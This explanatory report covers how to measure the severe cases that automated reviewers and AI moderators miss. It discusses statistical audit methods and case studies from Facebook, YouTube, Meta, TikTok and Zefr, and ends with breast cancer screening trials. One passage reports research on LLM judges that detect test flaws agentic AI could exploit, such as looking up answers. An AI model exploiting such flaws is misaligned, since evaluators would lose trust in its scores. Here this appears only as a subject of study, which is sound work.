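The missed share is the number of severe misses divided by the number of all items, so it can be tiny even when the reviewer misses most of the severe cases. After the clean sample of 1,000, the team could truthfully report that severe misses make up at most 0.3% of all items. A reviewer that flags nothing would miss every severe case and still meet that limit, with a missed share of 0.01%.

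To calculate recall from the missed share, the team also needs the number of severe cases the reviewer found. If people check every flagged item, the team already has this number. Otherwise, it has to estimate the number by sampling the flagged items too.

The method works well when the targets are common. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, software searches 100,000 sentences from company reports and flags 30,000. People check 300 of the other 70,000 and find nothing relevant, so at most 853 relevant sentences are missing. They also check 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant ones, so the flagged set contains at least 4,983. With 95% confidence, recall is at least 85%, and the audit took only 800 labels. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the limit on misses to 1,287 and lowered the minimum recall to about 79%.

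In AI evaluation the targets are often too rare for this. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, evaluated language-model judges that read transcripts of AI agents taking tests and looked for flaws in the tests, such as an answer the agent could look up. The researchers calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed flaws of each kind to estimate recall usefully. People would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many if 10% contained the flaw, and about a million at the 0.01% prevalence of the million-item example.

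Mohl and colleagues therefore sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, aiming for 25 of each from every test, and weighted the results to match the full set. They still struggled to reach 100 confirmed flaws. They estimated one judge's recall on broken tools at 74%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% to 100%.

### Looking where misses are more likely

The lower bound on labels holds because the misses could be anywhere in the pool. A team that has some idea where they are can search there first. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, study a method that does this in two ways. It divides the items into groups, called strata, and samples from every group in proportion to its size. Within each group, it favours items that the model seems more likely to have got wrong, for example because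 the model was unsure about them. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat\epsilon = \sum_j w_j \, \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z_{jk}\,\frac{p_{jk}}{q_{jk}}$$

Here $w_j$ is group $j$'s share of all items and $n_j$ is the number of labels spent on it. For the $k$-th sampled item, $z_{jk}$ is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, $p_{jk}$ is the chance of picking that item by plain random sampling within the group, and $q_{jk}$ is the method's chance of picking it. As in the importance sampling of model answers, the last fraction is a weight that corrects for the uneven sampling.

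Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, compared the method with random sampling on six data sets where they already knew the errors. They measured how much smaller its average squared error was. With random sampling that error shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, so their results translate directly into labels saved:

| Data | Model's error rate | Labels used | Random labels for the same precision |
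|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | about 900 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | about 3,200 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | about 80 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 200 | about 330 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | about 710 |

The number of labels saved depended on how well the scores predicted the errors. They predicted errors poorly on the breast cancer data, where using the scores without the groups was slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the groups fixed this. On a smaller set of handwritten digits, adding the groups made the results worse. There, 80 labels chosen using the scores alone did as well as about 275 random labels, but 80 chosen using both scores and groups did only as well as about 175. Adaptive importance sampling, which adjusts its choices as labels arrive, did even better on MNIST but worse on the breast cancer data.

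These experiments estimated a model's overall error rate, which includes false alarms, so they don't show how well the method would find misses in an unflagged pool. Even the lowest error rate in the table is about 200 times the rate of severe cases among the unflagged items in the million-item example. If the savings on the two data sets with the fewest errors carried over, the team would need roughly 15,000 to 22,000 labels instead of 138,000, but that estimate is probably optimistic.

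The reviewer's own score is the most convenient guide to its misses, but it helps find only the cases that the reviewer almost flagged. Suppose that 15 of the 20 misses are among the 20,000 unflagged items with the highest scores, and the other five could be anywhere in the remaining 969,921. People who read all 20,000 would find the 15 and raise the system's recall from 80% to 95%, which is well worth doing. But ruling out five misses in the rest of the pool would still take a sample of about 437,000 items with no misses in it.

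A severe case that the reviewer scored as completely harmless also distorts the estimate, because the method is unlikely to pick it and gives it a very large weight if it does. Most audits will miss the case and produce an estimate that is too low, while a rare audit will include it and produce one that is far too high. The average over many audits is correct, but a team usually has only one audit to go on.

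Large weights also increase the effect of each labelling mistake. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of software that looks for pregnancies in police crash reports, avoided taking only 15 reports from one large group because each would have had a weight above 300. One wrong label could then have accounted for most of the estimated false alarm rate.

### Comparing two independent reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching some more. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and a team can use it with two reviewers in place of two catches. If the first finds $n_1$ severe cases, the second finds $n_2$, and both find $b$ of the same ones, the estimated total is

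$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{b}$$

In the million-item example, the software finds 80 severe cases. Suppose a second reviewer finds 70, including 56 of those 80. The estimated total is $80 \times 70 / 56 = 100$. The software finds 56 of the second reviewer's 70 cases, so its estimated recall is 80%. Both estimates are correct. Together, the two reviewers find 94 different cases, leaving about six that neither finds.

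This method is attractive because it requires little human review. The second reviewer can be another program, and people have to check only the items that at least one of the two programs flagged. If the second program raised about as many false alarms as the first, people would have to check at most about 20,000 items.

The estimate is right only if the two reviewers miss cases independently. If the second reviewer also missed every case the software missed, all 70 of its finds would be among the software's 80. The estimated total would then be $80 \times 70/70 = 80$, which implies that the software missed nothing. Two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same cases. Even two careful people tend to find the same easy cases and overlook the same hard ones, so the method will usually underestimate the misses. It can also overestimate them if the two reviewers are good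 at different kinds of case, because their finds will overlap very little.

The proof about the two worlds also applies here, because everything that either reviewer flagged forms one larger pool, and labels inside that pool can't put a limit on the number of severe cases outside it. The estimate of six remaining cases comes entirely from the assumption that the two reviewers flag severe cases independently. With three or more reviewers, statisticians can detect some kinds of dependence among the reviewers, but not a kind of case that all of them miss.

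For example, the two annotators who read 80 conversations with the food-ordering agent marked 15 and 9 as defective, with 8 in common. These counts give an estimated total of about 17 defective conversations, one more than the two found between them. That is encouraging if they worked independently and all the defects were about equally noticeable. If some defects were much subtler than others, more could remain.

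### Working backwards from the share flagged

A reviewer's error rates also provide a way to estimate how many severe cases a stream contains, without opening any of its items. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the reasoning for language-model judges. The flags consist of severe cases that the reviewer caught and harmless items that it flagged by mistake. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of items flagged is

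$$p = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

In the million-item example, $p$ is 1.0079%, $f$ is 1% and $r$ is 80%. The formula gives $0.000079/0.79 = 0.0001$, which is the correct rate of 100 severe cases in a million. The reviewer found 80 of these, so it missed 20.

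The calculation takes recall as an input, so the team has to measure recall first. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that both error rates have to come from a calibration set, a separate collection of items that people have labelled. This set needs enough severe cases to measure recall, so the team still has to collect or plant them. If the planted cases are too easy, the measured recall will be too high and the estimate of misses too low.

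The correction also needs a reviewer that does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. A reviewer that guesses flags severe and harmless items at the same rate, which makes the correction's denominator zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero.

The numerator is a worse problem for rare harms. If the team in the example puts the false alarm rate at 0.99% when it is really 1%, the estimated number of severe cases rises from 100 to about 227. If the team puts it at 1.01%, the estimate is negative. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take about 3.8 million labelled harmless items, almost four times the number of items in the whole stream.

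When correcting for a classifier's false alarms gives a negative estimate, researchers usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of peer review, where a classifier judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. The classifier had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers recorded zero whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of a new set of pairs similar. This matters little if similar pairs are common. But for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 items, a zero recorded this way would not show whether the harm was present.

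The correction fails when a reviewer flags nothing. The share flagged is then zero, so the estimate can't be above zero, whatever the true prevalence. Zhang and colleagues point this out for the food-ordering agent's release gate, which passed all 100 conversations in a batch where an analyst confirmed 23 defects. If the gate's recall and false alarm rate are both zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The only remedy is for people to read some of the conversations the gate passed.

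The correction also assumes that both error rates are the same in the new stream as in the calibration set. The rates can change if people start using a chatbot differently, or if the mix of severe cases changes and the reviewer recognises some kinds better than others.

### When the auditors are wrong

Every method so far depends on the auditors' labels being correct. This assumption is especially doubtful in an audit of unflagged items, because people miss the most when what they are looking for is rare. Experienced radiologists missed 30% of cancers when one mammogram in 100 showed cancer. In the million-item example, severe items are far rarer, at only one in about 49,500 unflagged items.

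Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if auditors recognise at least a known share of severe cases, the team can allow for those they overlook by dividing the upper limit on the automated reviewer's misses by that share. If auditors find no severe cases in a sample of 1,000, the upper limit is 2,960 misses for perfect auditors and about 4,230 for auditors who recognise 70% of severe cases. Mohl and colleagues made a similar allowance when they planned their study. Perfect readers would need to find no flaws in 59 transcripts to show that fewer than 5% contain one. The researchers raised this number to about 75 for human readers who catch 80% of flaws and about 120 for a language-model judge that catches half.

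The team could measure its auditors' recall by seeding the sample with known severe cases. But their recall has to meet the minimum for every kind of severe case in the pool. If the auditors never recognise one kind, dividing by their average recall won't correct for it, and finding no severe cases in the sample won't put an upper limit on how many cases of that kind the automated reviewer passed.

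Auditors' false alarms make the automated reviewer look worse than it is, but they are easy to correct. If an auditor wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless items as severe, a sample of 138,000 unflagged items will produce about 14 false alarms and about three real misses, and several experts can recheck all 17. The remaining items are too many to recheck, so any severe ones the auditor overlooked stay hidden.

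Letting auditors see the automated judges' verdicts can also bias the measurement. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, people could see the judges' output while they graded the transcripts. This probably helped them confirm real flaws, since some were hard to notice unaided. But a person who sees that the judges found nothing may read less carefully and agree, which would make the judges' recall look too high. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their human grades may contain undetected misses. Mixing flagged and unflagged items and hiding the verdicts would avoid this particular bias.

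### Why an audit can't be reused after a fix

If a team fixes the misses it finds and then scores the new reviewer on the same sample, it can underestimate how many misses remain. Suppose a pool of unflagged items contains 20 severe cases. The team checks a sample of 138,000 items, finds three of the cases, and estimates that the whole pool contains about 22. It then adds rules that catch those three. The new reviewer misses nothing in the sample, so the estimate falls to zero, but the other 17 cases are still in the pool.

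Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the team to settle on the reviewer before anyone sees the labels used to certify it. Even learning that a reviewer passed or failed counts as seeing them if the team uses that result to design the next version. The old labels are still useful for development, but the new version normally needs a fresh sample. For rare harms, that can mean another 138,000 labels after each fix, so teams are strongly tempted to reuse the old ones.

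*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), which uses a dictionary of terms to select newspaper articles, applies the same rule. People checked 480 articles that the dictionary had flagged and 120 near misses. The study warns that anyone who revises the dictionary because of errors they found must test it on new articles. It does not report a recall figure because 120 near misses are too few to give a useful one.

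*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines how exceptions that silence false alarms build up in the rules of security software. It used a program to find these exceptions, and corrected the program's definitions twice when the output looked wrong. The researchers then checked the program by labelling changes by hand, 60 that it had classified as exceptions and 60 that it had not. They made further corrections to the program but kept the labels, reasoning that a human judgement about a change stays valid when the program is revised. The labels are still correct, but if they prompted any of those corrections, the program's score on them will be too high.

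An audit can still help a team choose between versions of a reviewer if the team fixes the list of versions beforehand. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, three versions flag 15%, 30% and 38% of the items. People check 300 unflagged items for each version and find nothing. The upper limits on the missed share are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84%, so a team with a target of 1% can choose the second version and spare its staff the extra reading the third would require. These limits are slightly higher than they would be if only one version were audited, because three audits have three chances to be wrong.

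### What lawyers and banks do

Lawyers routinely check samples of the documents that their software has set aside as irrelevant. They call this check an elusion test, and they call the share of those documents that are in fact relevant the elusion rate. They treat a sample with few or no relevant documents as evidence that the search was thorough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe their limit for a fixed pool as a version of this test.

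A search can have a low elusion rate and still have low recall. If 1% of a collection is relevant and the relevant documents the search missed make up 0.5% of the collection, the search has found only half of the relevant documents. In a collection of a million documents, that would be 5,000 missed documents, yet an elusion test would find only about one relevant document in every 200 it sampled. To estimate recall, lawyers have to compare the estimated number of missed documents with the number of relevant documents they found.

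The test works better for lawsuits than for finding rare, severe harms. In lawsuits, relevant documents are usually much more common than one in 10,000, and courts generally expect a reasonable search rather than a perfect one. A sample of a few thousand discarded documents can show that a search has not gone badly wrong, but it would rarely reveal that a single decisive email was missing.

Banks use software to monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, and many of its rules raise an alert when an amount or score crosses a threshold. To check whether a threshold is too high, a bank can have investigators examine activity that fell just short of it, which the industry calls below-the-line testing. The bank lowers the threshold if they find a lot that looks suspicious, and has some reason to leave it where it is if they find almost nothing.

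Suppose a rule raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a week. Investigators might examine a sample of customers who deposited between $8,000 and $10,000, which could catch someone who deposits $9,500 every week to stay below the limit. Like reading the unflagged items with the highest scores, this is an efficient way to find near misses.

But the investigators open nothing below $8,000, so their labels can't put an upper limit on the number of misses there, just as labels on flagged items can't do so for the unflagged pool. The sample would not include a launderer who spreads the cash over a dozen accounts, with $800 in each, or one who moves money through fake invoices and never deposits cash. If the bank has no rule for fake invoices, those payments have no threshold to fall just below, so sampling below every existing threshold would not find them. A random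 sample of all the transactions that raised no alert could include them, but laundering is rare enough that the sample would have to be very large, and an investigator might not recognise a fake invoice.

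## What happened when online platforms moved review from people to machines?

In March 2020 Facebook sent home the people who reviewed posts on Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube did much the same that spring. Over the next three months Instagram acted on about 80% fewer posts about suicide and self-harm, while YouTube removed more than twice as many videos as before. The difference seems to depend less on the software's quality than on what each company did with items no one was available to check. Platforms have since replaced many reviewers on purpose, and their published figures still contain far more information about wrongful removals than about missed harms.

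### When the reviewers went home

Rosen (2020), a Facebook vice-president, explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about self-harm and child exploitation. With fewer reviewers, Facebook removed or otherwise acted on fewer of these posts. The first-quarter figures below come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and those for the next two quarters come from Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

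| Posts acted on | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Instagram, hate speech | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |

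On Facebook, the number of self-harm posts acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020).

Most reviewers were working from home by August, but they could not do all of their old work there. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen said that graphic material is very hard to moderate at home with other people around, so the company had begun bringing a small number of reviewers back to the office. Losing a reviewer can also reduce automated removals, because Facebook's software uses each human decision to find and remove identical or similar posts, sometimes many of them. Removals of hate speech rose, however, because Facebook had extended its detection software, mainly in English and Spanish on Instagram.

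The shortage of reviewers isn't the only possible explanation for the fall. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) says that Facebook had filed some self-harm posts under its rules on violent content and reclassified them once it had more reviewers again, but it doesn't say how many. Facebook also widened its self-harm policy that summer to cover more types of graphic content, which would have added to the recovery. And the count for Facebook itself was already dropping, from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, with a two-thirds fall in a quarter when reviewers were at their desks for most of the time.

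People may also have posted more or less about self-harm during the lockdowns. Facebook could have checked this with its estimates of prevalence, which it defines as the share of views that go to violating content. But for self-harm it reported only that the share was below 0.05%, or one view in 2,000. The share could have risen fivefold, from 0.005% to 0.025%, without changing the published figure. For violent content and adult nudity, Facebook could not calculate prevalence that quarter.

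Still, the shortage of reviewers probably explains a good part of the fall, because both Instagram counts dropped sharply and then returned to about where they had started, and Facebook blamed the shortage. Facebook ranked posts so that its remaining reviewers saw the most harmful ones first, such as live videos. If the ranking worked, most of the posts Facebook failed to act on were milder, but it gave no breakdown by severity that would confirm this or show how many severe cases got through.

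YouTube faced the same shortage and described its choice in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It could limit removals to what its remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let software remove videos without a check, which would take down more harmless ones. It chose to remove more. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy than for other content, and removals in those two areas more than tripled.

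More removals do not necessarily mean fewer missed violations. If the share of removals that were correct in those two areas had fallen from 90% to 30%, tripling the removals would have caught no more real violations than before. YouTube did not publish that share, but its reversed decisions give some idea of how often it removed videos by mistake. Creators' appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

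Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the reinstated videos made up less than 1.5% of everything YouTube removed. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about half of them were mistakes. The true share of mistaken removals is probably between these two figures, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Facebook's reversals are harder to interpret because the company often could not offer an appeal. It let users register disagreement instead, and did not count those complaints as appeals until 2022.

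### Product reviews at Meta

Five years later Meta, Facebook's parent company, began to automate a different kind of review. Before it launches a feature or changes an algorithm, Meta assesses whether the change could violate privacy, harm minors or spread dangerous content. People used to do almost all of this work. Internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of it, the US broadcaster NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

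Under the new process, the team building a product fills in a questionnaire. In most cases it receives an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them. The team verifies that it has met these requirements before launch. Previously, risk assessors had to approve every update before it reached users. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, including those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

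Former employees objected mainly to giving product teams this power. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected less scrutiny to let more harmful changes reach users before anyone noticed the problem.

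Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. It neither confirmed nor denied the details when Fortune asked about them for *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy* (Burleigh, 2025). But its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but described a system that applies rules people have written in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and sends anything the rules don't cover to a person.

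A system like that could well be better than people at applying known requirements, since it checks every one each time. Rare, severe harms are harder to catch, because the risk assessment starts from answers given by people who want to launch the change. If they don't see that a new recommendation feature could put adults in touch with children, their answers may not lead the software to send it to a specialist. NPR's documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of youth risk, AI safety and violent content, where a wrongly classified change could do a lot of damage.

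The audits could reveal such mistakes, but Meta gave NPR no results from them. Even if auditors reread 300 automated approvals and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of all approvals could still be mistaken. An audit after launch also comes too late to prevent the first harm.

None of this shows that the old reviews were better, and nobody has published a miss rate for either system. Another former employee told NPR that outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. Those products had gone through human review.

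In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which relayed a New York Times report. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high-risk and novel ones. In a memo, Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, credited automation with more accurate and reliable results. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), published the following March, said that AI was now part of the core of Meta's risk review programme, where it fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems during development.

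### Language models as moderators

Meta was also handing the moderation of posts to machines. By May 2025 it was using language models to take posts out of the queue for human review when it was "highly confident" that they did not break its rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing team had caught. One system used a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits to detect that an account had been stolen. Each of these would look harmless to a person reviewing the account.

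These results are good evidence that human reviewers were missing a lot, but they don't show how much the software missed, just as the old security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found don't show how many it missed. The results also concern violations for which the software had plenty of examples to learn from. Meta promised to keep people in charge of the highest-risk decisions, such as reports to the police. But if the software passes a credible threat and no user reports it, those people won't see it.

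By June, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, which planned to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) both relayed these figures from the Financial Times. Meta said that in internal tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations. Employees complained that the models removed or hid harmless posts, that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected the last complaint.

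Averages like these can hide very different results on severe cases. Suppose that a set of posts contains 10,000 violations, of which 100 are severe, and that a mistake means either a missed violation or a wrongful removal. Both of the invented models below match Meta's percentages:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| Wrongful removals | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
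| Mistakes in total | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Severe cases caught, out of 100 | 70 | 20 | 95 |

Model A would be a disaster and Model B a great improvement. Only a breakdown by severity could tell them apart.

The 13% figure also depends on how Meta decided what counted as a mistake. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If Meta also used those reviewers' decisions as the right answers for the 13% figure, a harm that both they and the system missed would count as correctly passed. Meta had also used Google's Gemini for moderation, then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and results from testing one would be weak evidence about the other.

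In November employees raised their objections again with The Guardian, as Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reported. They said that Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, that the software often misunderstood context, especially outside English, and that users found it much harder to reach a person who could reverse a decision. Meta responded with the same two percentages it gave in June. Infobae notes that the published accounts omit how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error and which languages it included, and that nobody outside the company has verified the results.

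Almost all of the employees' complaints concern wrongful removals, as do the figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The rise may partly reflect more people reporting to the group, and not every incident was a mistake or the work of AI. Complaints are also skewed toward wrongful removals because people who lose an account know immediately, while the target of a threat that the software left up may not know the post exists.

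### TikTok

TikTok has cut its moderation staff too. LBC reports that the company laid off 400 content moderators in London in December 2025. It later cut 300 trust and safety jobs in Ireland and announced that it would lay off all 250 of its moderators in Nashville.

Lynda Ouazar, one of the London moderators, had helped to train the software. People and AI reviewed the same footage, and her team compared the results every week. She says the AI improved very slowly and her team always said it wasn't ready. Ali Law, a policy director at TikTok, said newer models can tell a knife in a cooking video from one in a violent encounter, but Ouazar denies that they can. The weekly comparisons might settle the disagreement if TikTok published them. The chair of a parliamentary committee accused the company of failing to provide evidence that the job cuts made moderation more effective.

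The self-harm livestream of August 2026 is weak evidence that the software misses severe harm. If TikTok's account is right, the software flagged the video and the failure came afterward. Viewers also reported the stream thousands of times, so the harm was not hard to recognize.

More worryingly, hundreds of copies were still on TikTok three weeks later. Ouazar reported one and heard within about an hour that a review had found no violation. TikTok's reply did not make clear whether software or a person had done the review. Either way, the reviewer passed a copy of a video that the company had already taken down, which should be one of the easiest severe cases to recognise.

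### Comparing six models with human reviewers

Zefr, a company that sells brand protection to advertisers, compared six AI models with human reviewers on 1,500 videos. It looked at three subjects that advertisers may want to avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Techopedia reproduces the results:

| Reviewer | Recall, death, injury and conflict | Precision, death, injury and conflict | Recall, all subjects | Precision, all subjects |
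|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Zefr concluded that people are more accurate. They were clearly more precise, but the results for misses were mixed. Across all subjects, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer relevant videos than people did. It missed 5% of the relevant videos on death, injury and conflict, compared with 4% for people and 36% for GPT-4o. A company that picked GPT-4o for its high precision would have missed about seven times as many of these videos as one that picked Gemini 2.0 Flash.

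Human reviewers cost about 40 times as much as GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the six models. For the price of human review, a company could run several models and have people check every video that any of them flagged. This might come close to human precision and miss very few harmful videos, but only if the models don't all overlook the same ones.

Zefr's results don't transfer easily to rare, severe harms. A news report about a war may put off an advertiser without harming anyone who watches it. The researchers also needed many relevant videos among their 1,500 to measure recall. If only one video in 10,000 were relevant, the human recall of 0.96 would probably fall because of the prevalence effect. The six models are also old by now, so current ones may do considerably better.

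### The error rates that platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, which could help test the complaint that Meta's software does worse outside English. But the Act does not specify whether an error means a wrongful removal, a missed violation or both.

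A platform could calculate its error rate by dividing the number of decisions it reversed on appeal by the number of automated removals. YouTube's rate would have been below 1.5% in one quarter of 2020, even though the company had knowingly accepted many more mistakes that quarter. This measure also leaves out harmful videos that the system missed, because there is no removal to appeal when a video stays up.

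Meta's global report, which is separate from its filings under the Act, covers both kinds of error to some extent. For wrongful removals, it gives enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, and describes it as a measure of over-enforcement. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta also stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. This figure is much lower than one removal in ten because it counts the same mistakes as a share of all posts rather than of removals.

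Some other published percentages can be mistaken for recall. TikTok says that software alone makes 85% of its removals. In 2020 Facebook said that it had found 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. Both are shares of the content the company acted on, so they leave out what it missed. If software finds 80 of 100 severe posts, users report another four and nobody notices the other 16, the company can truthfully say that it found 95% of the posts it removed before anyone reported them.

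Of the published figures, prevalence comes closest to measuring misses, because Meta estimates it from a sample of everything people view, including posts the software passed. It is also the best sign so far that language models are reducing misses. On Facebook, adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events. Both explanations are plausible, but the figures alone can't confirm either.

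These estimates can also change when reviewers label the sample differently. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained those reviewers. The rise was about as large as the improvement on Facebook that Meta credits to language models.

Prevalence is much less useful for measuring rare, severe harms. A threat that only its target sees adds one view to a total of billions, and even a large sample of views would be unlikely to include it. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that labels the sample misses the same violations as the model that moderates the posts, the published figure will be too low.

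## What do medical screening studies show about missed cases?

Medical screening is one of the few kinds of review where missed cases surface without anyone rechecking the unflagged items. If a radiologist wrongly clears a mammogram, the woman will often develop a lump or another symptom, and her diagnosis will enter a cancer registry. Researchers can wait two years and then match the registry against the list of women screened. They have used this method in a randomised trial to test whether automated review changes the number of missed cancers. Radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it and probably missed no more, while doing a little over half as much reading. The software never cleared an image by itself, and the evidence for letting it do so is much weaker.

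### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing and before the next screening is due. Around 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Researchers use them to calculate recall, which doctors call sensitivity:

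$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, by this measure, German screening found 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two radiologists read every mammogram.

Some interval cancers grow quickly after the screening, and others don't show on a mammogram at all, so many are not reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 cases and none in the other 82.

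The count also leaves out some missed cancers. A slow-growing cancer that a radiologist overlooks may cause no symptoms before the next screening. If the radiologist at that screening finds it, the cancer counts as a successful detection.

A single programme's interval cancer rate is a poor estimate of how many cancers its readers overlooked, because it also includes fast-growing tumours and tumours that were invisible on the images. The rate is much better for comparing two randomly chosen groups of women. Those tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference probably comes from how the images were read.

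### The Swedish trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

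The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after first looking at the images without the marks. The researchers told the radiologists to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers. The two interval cancer totals below are calculated from the published rates.

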